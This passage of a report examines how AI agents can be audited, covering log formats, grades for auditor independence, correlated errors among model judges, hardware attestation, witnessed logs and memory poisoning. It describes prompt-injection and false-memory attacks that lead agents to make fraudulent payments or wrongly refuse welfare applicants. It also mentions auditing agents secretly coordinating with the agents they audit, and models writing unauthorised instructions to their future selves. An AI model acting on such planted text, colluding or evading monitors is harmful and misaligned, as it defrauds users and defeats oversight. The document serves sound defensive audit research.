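All three tools come from the same research group, and Nian and colleagues call for independent replication. They have not yet completed an audit of a deployed agent that measures all five conditions and ends in a verdict. The evidence supports the claim that companies can produce much better records with a modest amount of extra time, but it does not yet show that auditors who receive those records reach better findings.

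### What three log formats record

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, although Shaw notes that a 2026 amendment postponed the obligation to December 2027 and August 2028. A company that wants to start now can choose among several record formats, which differ in what they preserve.

In *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) focus on the model's history. Their format records training runs, evaluations, deployments and changes to settings. It also records human decisions as separate events, so each approval has an owner, a reason and a scope. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The trail would show which version of the model was live, which prompt templates it used and who had approved the release. They also wrote a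 small Python library to show that developers can add such a trail with few changes to their code.

This format could show the buyer who switched off confirmation for payments under €20,000 and why. It has no event types for the agent's own steps, such as choosing a tool or handing a task to another agent, so Nian and colleagues describe it as complementary to their framework. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can replay the hash chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the trail. But replaying the chain can fail to reveal entries missing from the end, as the seven decisions that Shaw lost show.

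*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) covers the agent's steps directly. It is an individual Internet-Draft, which its author submitted to the IETF and the IETF has not endorsed. The August 2026 revision requires every entry to include the time, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action, the outcome, and whether the software wrote the entry before, during or after the action. High-risk systems must write one entry before every payment or delegation and another afterwards with the result. The order matters because an entry written after a payment cannot prove that anyone checked the payment beforehand.

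In the draft's example, an agent transfers £500. Six entries cover about 1.2 seconds, from the start of the session through a sanctions check, the decision to approve, the transfer and the close. One entry gives the amount, but the transfer's parameters appear only as a digest, so an auditor could not tell from the trail which account received the money. With the payment company's record, the auditor could reconstruct the parameters in exactly the same format, compute their digest and compare it with the one in the trail. A match would confirm the payment's details, while a mismatch would show only that something differed.

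Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, a draft for the company's Agent Governance Toolkit, has optional fields for the approver, the version of the rules and a digest of the parameters, but version 1.0 leaves these fields out of each entry's digest. If nobody approved a payment, an insider could later add the finance manager as approver and the chain of entries would still pass verification. The specification warns against relying on these fields to detect tampering, and says version 1.1 will include them in the digest. Until then, a company could record the approver in the general data field, which the digest covers.

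| Format | Parameters of a tool call | Who approved | Would the chain expose a changed approver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | No dedicated field | Separate event with owner, reason and scope | Yes |
| Sharif | Digest only | Optional details of a human intervention | Yes |
| Microsoft | Optional digest | Optional field | No, in version 1.0 |

Microsoft and Shaw also disagree about what should happen when the log fails. Microsoft does not allow logging to delay decisions. Events waiting for export go into a queue that holds 1,024 by default, and the software discards the oldest when the queue is full. Shaw would refuse the action rather than lose the entry. The choice can reasonably depend on the action. A purchasing agent that cannot make payments for ten minutes causes little harm, so the buyer should prefer that the agent refuse payments it cannot log, but might let it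 keep reading email.

None of these formats guarantees a full record of who asked for what. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* that existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events and do not consistently represent delegation or the user's intent.

A company that buys its agent from a vendor may have no say in the log format. Nian and colleagues propose an Auditability Card for this situation, a short disclosure that would accompany an agent or a research paper. Its six questions are which actions the system records, which phases it covers, which rules an auditor can check, how far responsibility can be traced, what protects the record and what happens when logs are missing. In their sample card, they report that Aegis has no built-in way to recover from missing logs. The buyer could send the questions to vendors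 before signing a contract. An auditor would still have to test the answers, since they would be the vendors' own claims.

### Objections

Nian and colleagues disagree with critics who think existing monitoring tools are enough. They argue that a dashboard may show prompts and tool names but leave out approvals, the caller's identity and any protection against editing. This is a fair criticism of current tools, but a vendor could answer it by adding those features to the dashboard. The buyer needs the missing approval field, and which product supplies it makes little difference.

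Nian and colleagues disagree with those who expect better-behaved models to make audits less important. They argue that many failures come from changing tools, outside services and human approvals, which training the model does not fix. In the case of Tuesday's payment, a better model might ignore an instruction hidden in an email, but even a perfectly behaved model could pay the thief if someone had planted a false account number in the agent's memory.

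The objection that record-keeping slows agents down applies more to storing entries than to computing digests. *Governed MCP* (2026) reports 0.73 microseconds for a hash-chained log entry, and Sharif estimates about two milliseconds for a signed one. Safely storing the entry before the agent proceeds took about 13 milliseconds in Shaw's tests, or 45% of the server's time per decision at low load. One customer's agents could make a median of 58.5 decisions per second before delays became excessive. With ten decisions per invoice, that is almost six invoices a second, far more than a pump manufacturer receives. A company with thousands of busy agents, or with a distant database, would have a problem. When Shaw added a tenth of a second to each exchange with the database, throughput fell to about one decision per second.

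A checkpoint like Aegis is likely to cost the buyer more in staff time than in delay. If the buyer's agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day, the checkpoint would add about 17 seconds of delay in total. At a false-positive rate of 1.2%, it would also wrongly stop 24 calls a day, and somebody would have to look at each one.

Storing the log costs little if it contains mostly digests. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. That estimate excludes the emails, database answers and model outputs behind the digests, which need a separate store. Reading the log is harder than storing it. Ojewale and colleagues point out that a busy system can generate millions of records, so auditors need software to filter them and find anomalies.

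Privacy is the most serious objection, because the details that make a log useful are often personal. Supplier emails contain names, phone numbers and bank details. EU law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. Sharif replaces the deleted entry with a "tombstone", which records when and why it was deleted and keeps the original digest so that the rest of the chain can still be verified. In principle this satisfies both demands, but it also lets an insider destroy the entry for Tuesday's payment and label it a privacy request, so an auditor would have to match each tombstone with a genuine request.

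Keeping only digests protects privacy less than it might appear to, because payment details are short and predictable. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a digest to recover the original data, but someone who suspects a particular account and amount can compute the digest and check for a match. An auditor could use the same technique to confirm a payment. Ojewale and colleagues recommend recording as little personal content as possible, controlling who can read the log and logging every inspection. They also warn against using such logs to justify surveillance of employees. Nian and colleagues list redaction and encryption as possible remedies, but accept that they have not shown which methods keep enough detail for an audit.

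Proposals differ on whether the log should include the reasoning that many models write out before they act. Samanta would record the path to each decision and the alternatives the agent rejected. Sharif makes a digest of the reasoning optional, and the digest is useful only if someone keeps the text elsewhere. Written reasoning is bulky, may repeat personal data from the email, and can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Ojewale and colleagues cite research on such unfaithful explanations.

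The buyer should probably keep the reasoning anyway, in a restricted store and for a limited time, but treat it as a lead. If the model wrote that the supplier's account changes need no confirmation, the auditor could look for that sentence in the email and in the memory database. If it wrote that the finance manager had approved the payment, the auditor would still have to confirm that with the manager.

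## The case for grading the independence of auditors and evidence

Suppose the buyer fixes its records by adding the approval field, logging every memory lookup and signing each entry. Its internal audit department then has a second AI agent check the month's payments, and builds it on the purchasing agent's model because the buyer already has a contract with that provider. If a sentence in the supplier's email led the purchasing agent to treat account changes as needing no confirmation, it may have the same effect on the auditing agent. The department also depends on the log it receives, which an administrator with the signing key could have rewritten beforehand.

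In September 2026 Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed a way to score these weaknesses. Professional codes for accountants treat an auditor as either independent or not, based on personal and financial ties to the client. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that an audit report on an agent should also state which technical components the auditor shares with the agent and who could have altered the evidence.

### The three grades

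The scheme grades each audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. Principal independence (P) depends on who controls the auditor. Substrate independence (S) depends on which technical components the auditor and the agent share, such as a model, tools, safety filters or hosting, because a failure in a shared component can affect both. Evidence independence (E) depends on who could have tampered with the records unnoticed.

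| Grade | P: who controls the auditor | S: what auditor and agent share | E: what the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model family and version, prompts, filters, tools and hosting | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Tools, filters or hosting, but not the model version | Provider logs that the agent cannot edit |
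| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Signed records in a log with outside witnesses, so nobody can rewrite them later unnoticed |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator or insurer, appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No AI component, and separate access to the data | Records from attested machines, so the provider cannot invent them in the first place |

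The overall grade is the lowest of the three, because someone who wants an undeserved clean opinion needs to defeat only one safeguard. A captured auditor will sign a false opinion, an auditor with the agent's blind spots will miss what the agent missed, and altered records can support a false account. A regulator-appointed auditor (P = 3) therefore gets an overall grade of 0 if it runs the agent's own model (S = 0) and relies on the agent's own account of events (E = 0). The buyer's internal audit scores P = 1, S = 0 and E = 1, so its overall grade is also 0.

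People and simple programs can score well on S. An employee who repeats a check by hand shares no model or filter with the agent, so that check gets grade 3. A short program that compares two account numbers also gets grade 3 if it doesn't read them through the agent's connection. The scales also apply when an agent audits people's work. A model that checks invoices drafted by a model of its own family gets a 0.

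### Nine judges and about two votes

The benefit of a second auditor depends on whether it misses the same faults. If the agent misses a fault with probability p₁, the auditor misses it with probability p₂, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

If an auditor and another check each miss 10% of faults, and their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. At a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% get past both. At a correlation of 1, the full 10% do, so the auditor catches no faults that the other check misses.

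The buyer might try to compensate by running more auditing agents. Suppose n auditors each miss a fault with probability p, and any two have correlation ρ. The share of auditors who miss it then has variance p(1−p)/n × [1 + (n−1)ρ]. For a smaller number of fully independent auditors, n_eff, the variance would be p(1−p)/n_eff. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent auditors:

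n_eff = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5 even a thousand auditors are worth no more than two.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how strongly errors correlated across nine models from seven developers. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, for 1,000 pairs that 100 people had each labelled. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, and adding more such models could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

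Some of these errors may come from sentences that people also read differently, since the majority view counted as the right answer. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. It was worth 2.35 and 2.48 votes on two other sets of sentence pairs, and 1.99 on a test of choosing the better of two answers. None of these tasks is an audit, so a panel auditing agents could be worth more or fewer votes.

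Choosing models from different developers helped little. Pairs from the same developer had an average correlation of about 0.44, against 0.39 for other pairs, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharing a developer mattered more, but also that more accurate models make more similar errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable. The buyer therefore can't count on better models to solve the problem.

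Lowering the correlation may not prevent many joint mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open models on fixed true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. This is because correlation affects only the second term in the formula for joint misses. That term made up about half of the joint errors, and a less accurate partner increases the first term.

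In a test closer to auditing, Song (2026), *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the pieces found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's leading model raised this to 56.7%. However, two reviews by that other model did about as well as the mixed pair, so it may simply have been the better reviewer. A cheaper model from a third developer did no better than the original model. The pairing that found 56.7% was also among the best Song could have chosen.

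The S grade therefore leaves out the auditing agent's accuracy, which the buyer should care about. A weak model from a different developer than the audited agent's would score higher than a strong model from the same developer, but might find fewer problems.

An auditor can detect some shared mistakes without knowing the right answers. It could ask two models whether a payment followed the rule, then separately ask both whether it broke the rule. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error. But if both models answer both questions wrongly, the auditor can't tell them apart from two models that are right. In three of the datasets that Gorbett and colleagues used, between 8% and 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and this method could prove only 2% to 11%.

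### Faults that every similar auditor misses

A panel with an effective number of two may catch fewer faults than two independent auditors would. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a model of common-cause failure from reliability engineering to estimate how many faults escape. Two backup generators that share a fuel tank can both fail if the fuel is contaminated. Similarly, a hidden instruction that works on every model in a family will get past any number of auditors from that family.

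In the model, a fault has probability γ of defeating all the auditors through something they share. Otherwise each auditor misses it independently, with probability q. The chance that k auditors all miss it is

P(all k miss) = γ + (1−γ)qᵏ

Adding auditors shrinks only the second term. The paper rounds Kohli's panel to two votes, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44, and assumes that each auditor misses 10% of faults. This gives a γ of 4.6% and a q of about 5.6%. Together, two auditors then miss 4.9% of faults and nine miss 4.6%, while two fully independent auditors would miss 1%.

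The 4.6% floor may be too high. Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, pointed out that the same correlation could arise if some faults are harder to find than others, even if no fault is one that every auditor is bound to miss. In one such model, nine auditors miss only 0.94%. The paper now treats 4.6% as an upper limit and acknowledges that only tests with three or more auditors could distinguish the two explanations. Auditors can also fail together without sharing anything. The paper cites a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson in which 27 programs written independently to one specification failed together far more often than expected by chance.

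### The seven-step protocol

To grade an audit of the buyer's purchasing agent, an auditor would:

1. List the agent's memory, tools, credentials and delegation chain, and do the same for any auditing agent.
2. Establish who deploys, pays for, hosts and can instruct each party, using contracts and payment records. This determines P.
3. Compare the models, tools, filters and hosting of both sides, as they were when the agent ran. This determines S, which cannot exceed 1 if either side withholds the information.
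4. Collect the records the opinion will depend on and grade each one. The weakest of these records determines E.
5. Test the agent with injected invoices and similar attacks, using tools that differ from its own by at least one grade on S.
6. Have a named person decide on the opinion.
7. Publish the opinion with all three grades, so that readers can compare them with a minimum for the level of risk.

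The suggested minimums are (1, 1, 1) for low-risk agents, (2, 2, 2) for high-risk ones and (3, 2, 3) where safety is critical. Step 3 requires the run-time configuration because a component's name and version can be misleading. The paper cites a package of safety filters that shipped with most of its rules silently switched off.

### Three audits of a procurement agent

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the grades to an invented agent that matches orders, invoices and delivery receipts and flags exceptions. In the self-review, the agent reports on its own exceptions each month (0, 0, 0). In the internal audit, a second agent from the same model family repeats the matching from the provider's logs (1, 0, 1). In the external audit, an outside firm uses another vendor's model and a rule-based matching program, and the agent runs on an attested machine with a witnessed log (2, 3, 3).

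For each fault the agent missed, the model multiplies the chance that the auditor notices it by the chance that the auditor then reports it. The result is zero if the evidence contains no usable trace. In the internal audit, the auditing agent notices 9.9% of the faults in the two classes it can see, and the team reports 60% of those, which gives 5.9%. In the external audit, the lowest result is 77.3%, from a notice rate of 85.9% and a report rate of 90%.

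| Fault that the agent missed | Self-review | Internal audit, same model family | External audit, attested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's note suppresses an exception | 0% | 5.9% | 77.3% |
| A duplicate invoice names a different payee | 0% | 5.9% | 90.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log | 0% | 0% | 90.0% |
| The agent and the auditing agent secretly coordinate | 0% | 0% | 77.3% |

These percentages are calculated from the paper's chosen parameters. Nobody planted faults in a real agent and counted how many an auditor found. The 5.9% figure is based on the assumptions that 90% of a same-family auditor's misses come from shared components and that an internal team reports 60% of what it finds. Varying these two numbers over the paper's plausible ranges gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find themselves, so a department whose staff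 phone suppliers about changed accounts could do much better.

The 77.3% is less well supported because it assumes that only 5% of the external auditor's misses come from a common cause, a figure from an engineering standard for diverse electronic systems. Kohli's panel implies about 46% for models from different developers. If the rule-based program is credited only for the duplicate invoices it can check, the external audit's worst case falls to 45.8%.

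Some conclusions are more robust. The internal audit detects no rewritten logs under any choice of the two parameters, because an operator who controls the log can change it without leaving a trace. This is nearly true by definition, but easy to overlook when a company has a real audit team and a second agent. The external audit's worst case is also far above the internal audit's in every variant in the paper.

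The overall ranking is also fairly stable. The paper compared all 64 possible combinations of grades in pairs. Among pairs with different overall grades, the higher-graded combination had the better worst case 70.5% of the time and the poorer one 5.4% of the time, and the rest were ties. Averaging the three grades would be a poor substitute for taking the lowest, because the average overstated the worst case in 92% of combinations, while the lowest grade did so in 27%. Multiplying the grades overstated it in 16% but understated it more often than taking the lowest did.

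The model also suggests that hiring an outside firm may be the wrong first step. An outside firm that uses the agent's own model family on a tamper-evident log has a worst case of 8.9%. An internal team with different technology and attested records has a worst case of 51.6%, or 30.6% if the rule-based program is again credited only for what it checks.

### How attestation works

A signature on a log entry proves that someone with the key signed it. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, points out that it doesn't prove what software was running. If the operator had swapped the model or disabled a filter, the altered system could still sign a well-formed record.

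Attestation addresses this with evidence from hardware that the operator cannot reprogram. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the IETF's description of the general design, separates three roles. The attester produces evidence about itself, the verifier compares that evidence with expected values, and the relying party decides what to do with the result. For the buyer, the attester could be the machine that runs the agent, the verifier could be an independent checking service, and the relying party could be the auditor.

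*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for verifying that a guardrail, a program that checks what an agent receives and produces, ran. The guardrail runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's other software cannot read or change. When the program loads, the environment computes a digest of its code. For each response, the environment signs a statement containing this digest and a digest of the agent's input and output. A user checks the signature, compares the code digest with one computed from the published code, and confirms that the other digest matches the conversation.

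The checks caught all 210 simulated attempts to change the guardrail's code, the signed statement or the response. Sokolov added a fresh random number from the verifier to each statement so that an operator cannot reuse an old statement. Sokolov also added a digest representing the model to the attested state. In a small test, the verifier detected a replayed statement, a changed model digest and a forged outcome. The test used an emulated security chip and a stand-in for the model, so it showed that the procedure works but not that real hardware is secure.

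Attestation proves only which code ran, and Jin and colleagues warn against advertising it as proof of safety. One guardrail in their experiments caught just 54% of unsafe examples, and a dishonest developer can study the published code to find ways around it. The agent also reached its language model through an outside company's interface, so the digest covered the code that called the model but not the model itself. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes how to extend the protection to the graphics processors that run a model, but many agents use a model hosted by a provider that gives customers no such proof.

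The Blackwell paper (2026) describes a design in which the graphics processor releases its encryption keys only after the checks on the whole system succeed.

A digest is also useless to someone who doesn't know what code it stands for. A vendor that keeps its code secret can prove that a particular program ran, but not that the program is any good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a remedy in which an auditor inspects the code privately and ties the audit result to the code's digest. Customers can then check that the program they are using is the one the auditor approved.

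Finally, the hardware can be compromised. *PAL\*M* (2026), a design for attesting facts about AI models, explicitly excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to one manufacturer's technology, lists two papers from this year on such attacks. These attacks matter for the evidence grade because the company hosting the machine has physical access to it, and grade 3 is supposed to hold even if the host is dishonest. Ghanem and Al-Bander accept that no grade on their scale covers compromised hardware.

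Even flawless attestation would not have prevented the buyer's loss. It could have shown that the approved program, unmodified, read the supplier's email on Tuesday and paid the thief. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes attesting behaviour as well, by checking an agent's observed actions against limits derived from the job it is authorised to do. This check would have helped only if the buyer's limits ruled out payments to unconfirmed accounts.

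### How witnessed logs work

Attestation concerns how a record was created, while a witnessed log protects the record afterwards, including against the operator. A hash chain alone doesn't protect against the operator, who can recalculate it or cut off its end. According to the Austrian security centre A-SIT, a dishonest log operator can also show different versions of the log to different users.

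The operator of a witnessed log regularly publishes a checkpoint, a short digest that covers every entry so far. An outside witness signs each new checkpoint only after verifying a mathematical proof that the log still contains, unchanged, every entry covered by the last checkpoint it signed. An auditor can then ask for proof that a particular entry, such as a payment, is covered by the signed checkpoint.

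transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one witness is enough to show that nobody has removed or changed old entries, but it takes several to show that everyone sees the same log. If the buyer's log had hourly checkpoints, an administrator could still drop the last few minutes of entries before the next checkpoint, but could not remove or change last week's.

Witnesses don't read the entries, so they will sign a log of false statements as readily as an accurate one. They also may not be independent of one another. transparency.dev describes a network of 15 witness devices with different custodians, but a single team operates the network and stakes its reputation on it. Software can also miscount independent confirmations. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-49834* describes a flaw in a verification program that users could configure to require confirmation from several logs.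 The program counted several entries from one log as separate logs, so an attacker who controlled a single log could meet the requirement.

### What a record covers

An authentic record can still be incomplete. Suppose the buyer's program logs only the first twenty items the memory database returns, and the March note about phoning the finance manager is the twenty-third. Even if the log entry were signed, witnessed and attested, an auditor who took it for the full result would wrongly conclude that the agent never received the note.

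Joel Hillier of Certisyn, a verification company, found this problem in the company's own records after applying the three grades to them. Certisyn had taken digests of the content at 3,413 public addresses, but it had to exclude 82 of them because its software might have read only part of the content. In 74 of those cases, the software had stopped reading exactly at its limit of about 8.4 million bytes, so the digests were correct but covered only the beginning of each file.

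Ghanem and Al-Bander added a declaration of scope to every record that an audit opinion depends on. The declaration covers whether the observation finished, which population the record comes from, and what the record's maker left out and why. They keep it separate from the evidence grade because a record's completeness doesn't show whether it is genuine. If a record has no declaration, the auditor may draw conclusions only about the part observed.

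The declaration could be wrong, so the auditor has to test it. If the buyer declares that its log covers every payment in March, the auditor can compare the log with the payment company's list. If the list shows 212 transfers and the log shows 209, three payments need an explanation, however well the buyer has protected the other 209 records.

### Objections

Computing power is a small part of the cost. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the protected environment slowed the guardrail and the agent's responses by 25% to 38%. It also needed a machine that cost 18.5 times as much, but that raised the price only from about one cent an hour to 19 cents, or roughly $1,700 a year if the machine runs constantly. The buyer's loss on Tuesday was more than ten times that amount. An outside firm, a second model vendor and staff who can check the proofs would cost far more than the machine. For P = 3, money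 may not be enough, because there are hardly any auditors for agents yet whom a third party appoints and pays.

Auditors can also raise false alarms, which the numerical study ignores. An auditor who flagged every payment would appear to catch everything under the study's formula. Under the protocol, auditors who have measured their detection rate should therefore publish their false-alarm rate beside it.

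If a vendor refuses to disclose which model or filters it uses, S is capped at 1, and the audit cannot reach the high-risk minimum however much the buyer spends on the rest of it. The cap is a reasonable default when the auditor is another AI agent, since the two agents might run on the same model. The grading procedure also applies the cap to a program that only compares account numbers, where it makes less sense because such a program cannot share a model with the agent. Even when a vendor does disclose this information, the grade is only reliable if the vendor is telling the truth.

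Even with full disclosure, a list of shared components is only a proxy for the correlation between errors, which is hard to measure. One method compares AI judges with reference answers, but it fails if the people who built the reference share the judges' biases. *A Closed-Form Estimator and Diagnostic Battery for Anchor-Judge Error Correlation* (2026) proposes a way to measure these shared biases, but every real panel in its tests failed the preliminary check that the paper's method requires.

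The grades are also not calibrated against one another, so a 2 for the auditor's independence may not be worth as much as a 2 for the evidence. In the paper's model, the internal team with different technology and attested records (1, 3, 3) fails the high-risk minimum, although its worst case of 51.6% is better than the 45.8% of an audit that just meets it (2, 2, 2). Audits with an overall grade of 1 have worst cases from 0% to 51.6%, which is why the protocol requires all three grades in the report.

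The top evidence grade has a similar problem. None of the four faults in the study requires it, so moving from E = 2 to E = 3 improves no result. If the study included a provider that invents records before anyone signs them, every audit below E = 3 would have a worst case of zero. The buyer's need for attested machines therefore depends on whether it thinks its providers might invent records in this way.

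Ghanem and Al-Bander call their minimums placeholders and describe an experiment whose results could replace them. Researchers would plant known faults in test agents, have auditors at each S grade look for them, and measure how often the auditors fail together. Until someone does this, the buyer can use the grades to find an obvious weakness, such as an auditing agent that runs on the same model as the purchasing agent, but not to decide how much independence is enough.

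## Persistent memory: which stored item led to an action?

An auditor might open Tuesday's email and find only an invoice and a polite request to use the supplier's new account, with no hidden instruction. Three weeks earlier, however, the agent had read another email that seemed to come from the same supplier and had saved this entry: "Bearings supplier has changed banks, new account ends in 4471, finance has confirmed by phone." On Tuesday the database returned this entry together with the March note asking for a phone call, and the agent assumed the call had been made, although nobody had phoned.

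The buyer's log of outside calls looks normal on both days. In the first session, the agent fetched an email and paid nobody. On Tuesday, it fetched another email, looked up the supplier in its memory and made a payment with a valid token. The false memory entry connects the two sessions, but the log omits what the agent writes to memory and reads from it. Logging those reads and writes would help only if the record of Tuesday's lookup identified the entry, and the entry identified the email it came from.

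### How an agent's memory works

Persistent memory outlasts the session and is stored outside the model, usually as short texts that the buyer can read, edit and delete. It differs from the model's weights, the numbers set during training, which all the provider's customers share. The buyer can't find or correct a supplier's account number in the weights. Persistent memory also differs from the current conversation, the text the model receives for the current task, which disappears when the session ends unless a program saves it.

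People write some entries, as the finance manager did in March. The model writes most of the others, because the buyer's program prompts it after each session to choose what to keep. Muse, the personal assistant that Meta released in September, writes entries far more often. According to TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026), Muse updates its pages about each user and the user's contacts every hour and analyses the day's conversations every night.

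Agents also write summaries when a task gets too long for the model to take in all the text, and then work from those summaries. *OpenAI’s models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI found 27 summaries containing unauthorised instructions written by the model during a single training run. At least one of them changed later behaviour. An auditor who finds a strange instruction in memory therefore can't assume that an employee or an attacker put it there.

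Many databases retrieve entries by converting each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and returning the few entries whose numbers are closest to those for the current task. Over time, the program merges entries on the same subject and condenses old ones. *Always-On Agents* warns that a condensed entry can lose its sources and still do well in recall tests. Deleting an entry may remove it only from the search results, leaving copies in summaries and caches.

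A harmful entry can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot*, Illingworth (2026) describes telling a research tool to collect only peer-reviewed work and then forgetting the rule. For months the tool skipped preprints and laboratory reports that had since become important, without showing an error. A log of its actions would have listed the papers it collected but not the ones it skipped.

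### What an auditor needs for each entry

The table lists the fields that would let an auditor connect the false entry to the payment.

| Field | For the false entry | How the auditor uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An email from three weeks earlier, with its message identifier | Opens the email and compares the sender's address with the supplier's |
| Writer | The agent, summarising without review | Checks whether the agent had any evidence of a phone call |
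| Time | The minute at which the agent saved it | Looks for other entries from the same session |
| Later changes | The program merged it with an older supplier entry a week later | Recovers both earlier versions |
| Retrievals | The database returned it on Tuesday, second of six entries | Confirms that the model received it, and what else it received |
| Actions influenced | Drafting and releasing the payment of €18,400 | Repeats the decision without the entry |

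For each entry, the record proposed in *Always-On Agents* also includes the authority that lets it influence actions, the users and tasks it applies to, and its type, such as evidence, preference or policy. According to the survey, most memory systems explicitly represent only an entry's content. A supplier's email is evidence that somebody wants to use a new account, but it can't establish that the buyer's own finance department has confirmed the change. In this case, a program that recorded source and type could have refused to save the email as a confirmation.

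The history of changes matters because facts go out of date. In *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem*, Bronsdon (2026) cites a test in which an agent that only added entries to its memory scored 0.21 once the facts had changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. If a supplier really does change banks, the buyer's database will contain two account numbers, and the auditor will need to know which one was current on the day of a payment.

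The auditor can trace the false entry in minutes if it has a source field. Otherwise, the auditor can search the mailbox for the account number, which is distinctive enough to find, but a vague sentence about relaxed payment checks might match dozens of emails. Asking the agent where it learned something is unreliable because it may invent an answer. Android Authority reports that users of Google's Gemini now struggle to find individual stored facts because an activity log has largely replaced the old list of memories.

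Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) assembled ten benchmarks for memory systems in *HEAMS*. One tests whether a system can report its entries and their origins fully and without fabrication, and others test deletion, retention rules and resistance to planted content. They found that systems that perform tasks well can still do badly on privacy, security and user control, so a buyer can learn little from a vendor's accuracy score about whether the memory can be audited. They also published a documentation template, the Agent Memory System Card, which the buyer could request alongside the Auditability Card.

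### How much research covers memory audits

*Always-On Agents* classified 435 works by the stages of memory handling they mainly address. Of these, 269 (62%) focus on retrieval and 200 (46%) on writing. Fewer focus on auditing, which means reconstructing which records justified an action (88 works, 20%), on forgetting (66, 15%), or on rollback, which means undoing decisions based on a bad record (27, 6%).

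The survey started with 97 works, followed citations and then searched four research databases in fifteen rounds. Eight of those rounds targeted neglected subjects such as deletion and rollback, and added 171 works. The shares for auditing and forgetting are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for the whole field. A second person independently coded 236 of the works, and agreement on the stages was 0.82, where 1 is complete agreement. The survey presents its counts as scoping estimates and does not claim to cover every publication.

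The 88 works with this label don't necessarily offer a tested audit method. None of the 435 works reports how often a system recovered from corrupted memory or what resources the recovery took. Most of the 87 works on validating entries before use address validation only indirectly, by filtering search results. But the share of works on forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% for 2023 to 46% for 2026.

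### What a single false entry can do

Memory poisoning is the planting of false information in an agent's memory. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint in which an agent stores a false claim from a web page and relies on it weeks later in an unrelated task. The delay makes poisoning hard to investigate because the attacker's text is no longer in the conversation when the damage occurs.

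*The Containment Gap* (Hossain, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain, AutoGPT and the OpenAI Agents SDK. Two raters used documentation, source code and published security studies to judge whether each toolkit had six kinds of protection. None of the toolkits turned on any of the six by default. All three lacked a check on what enters long-term memory, in the OpenAI toolkit's case because it had no built-in memory layer.

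The researchers used LangChain to build an agent for a simulated benefits office. In each run, it decided 40 invented welfare claims based on income and household size. At the eleventh claim, the researchers added one false policy note to its memory, with an instruction to refuse poorer applicants from one region. With a small open model, the agent then refused every eligible applicant the note targeted, and its average accuracy fell from 91% to 56%. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o also followed the note every time, but they made fewer other mistakes, so their accuracy fell only from 100% to 87.5%.

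The harm was harder to see with a five-condition policy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 90%, which an overseer could easily dismiss as noise, but wrongful refusals in the targeted region rose from 25% to 87.5%. The buyer faces a similar problem, since one fraudulent payment among a month's 212 transfers would barely change the overall error rate.

The proposed remedy is a short program that checks each entry before the agent saves it and discards any that fail. The check took about 0.016 milliseconds per entry with the small model. It stopped the false note in every test except the one that used GPT-4o-mini with the five-condition policy, where one in six targeted decisions still went wrong.

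This defence takes few resources, but the test was favourable to it. The program looks for known wording, such as phrases that override a policy or deny people by group, and Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could rephrase the note to avoid detection. The program also applies its strictest checks only to entries from outside. The buyer's agent wrote the false bank entry itself, in ordinary words, so the program would have let it through. A rule that only the accounting system may supply account numbers would have worked better, because it doesn't depend on recognising suspicious language.

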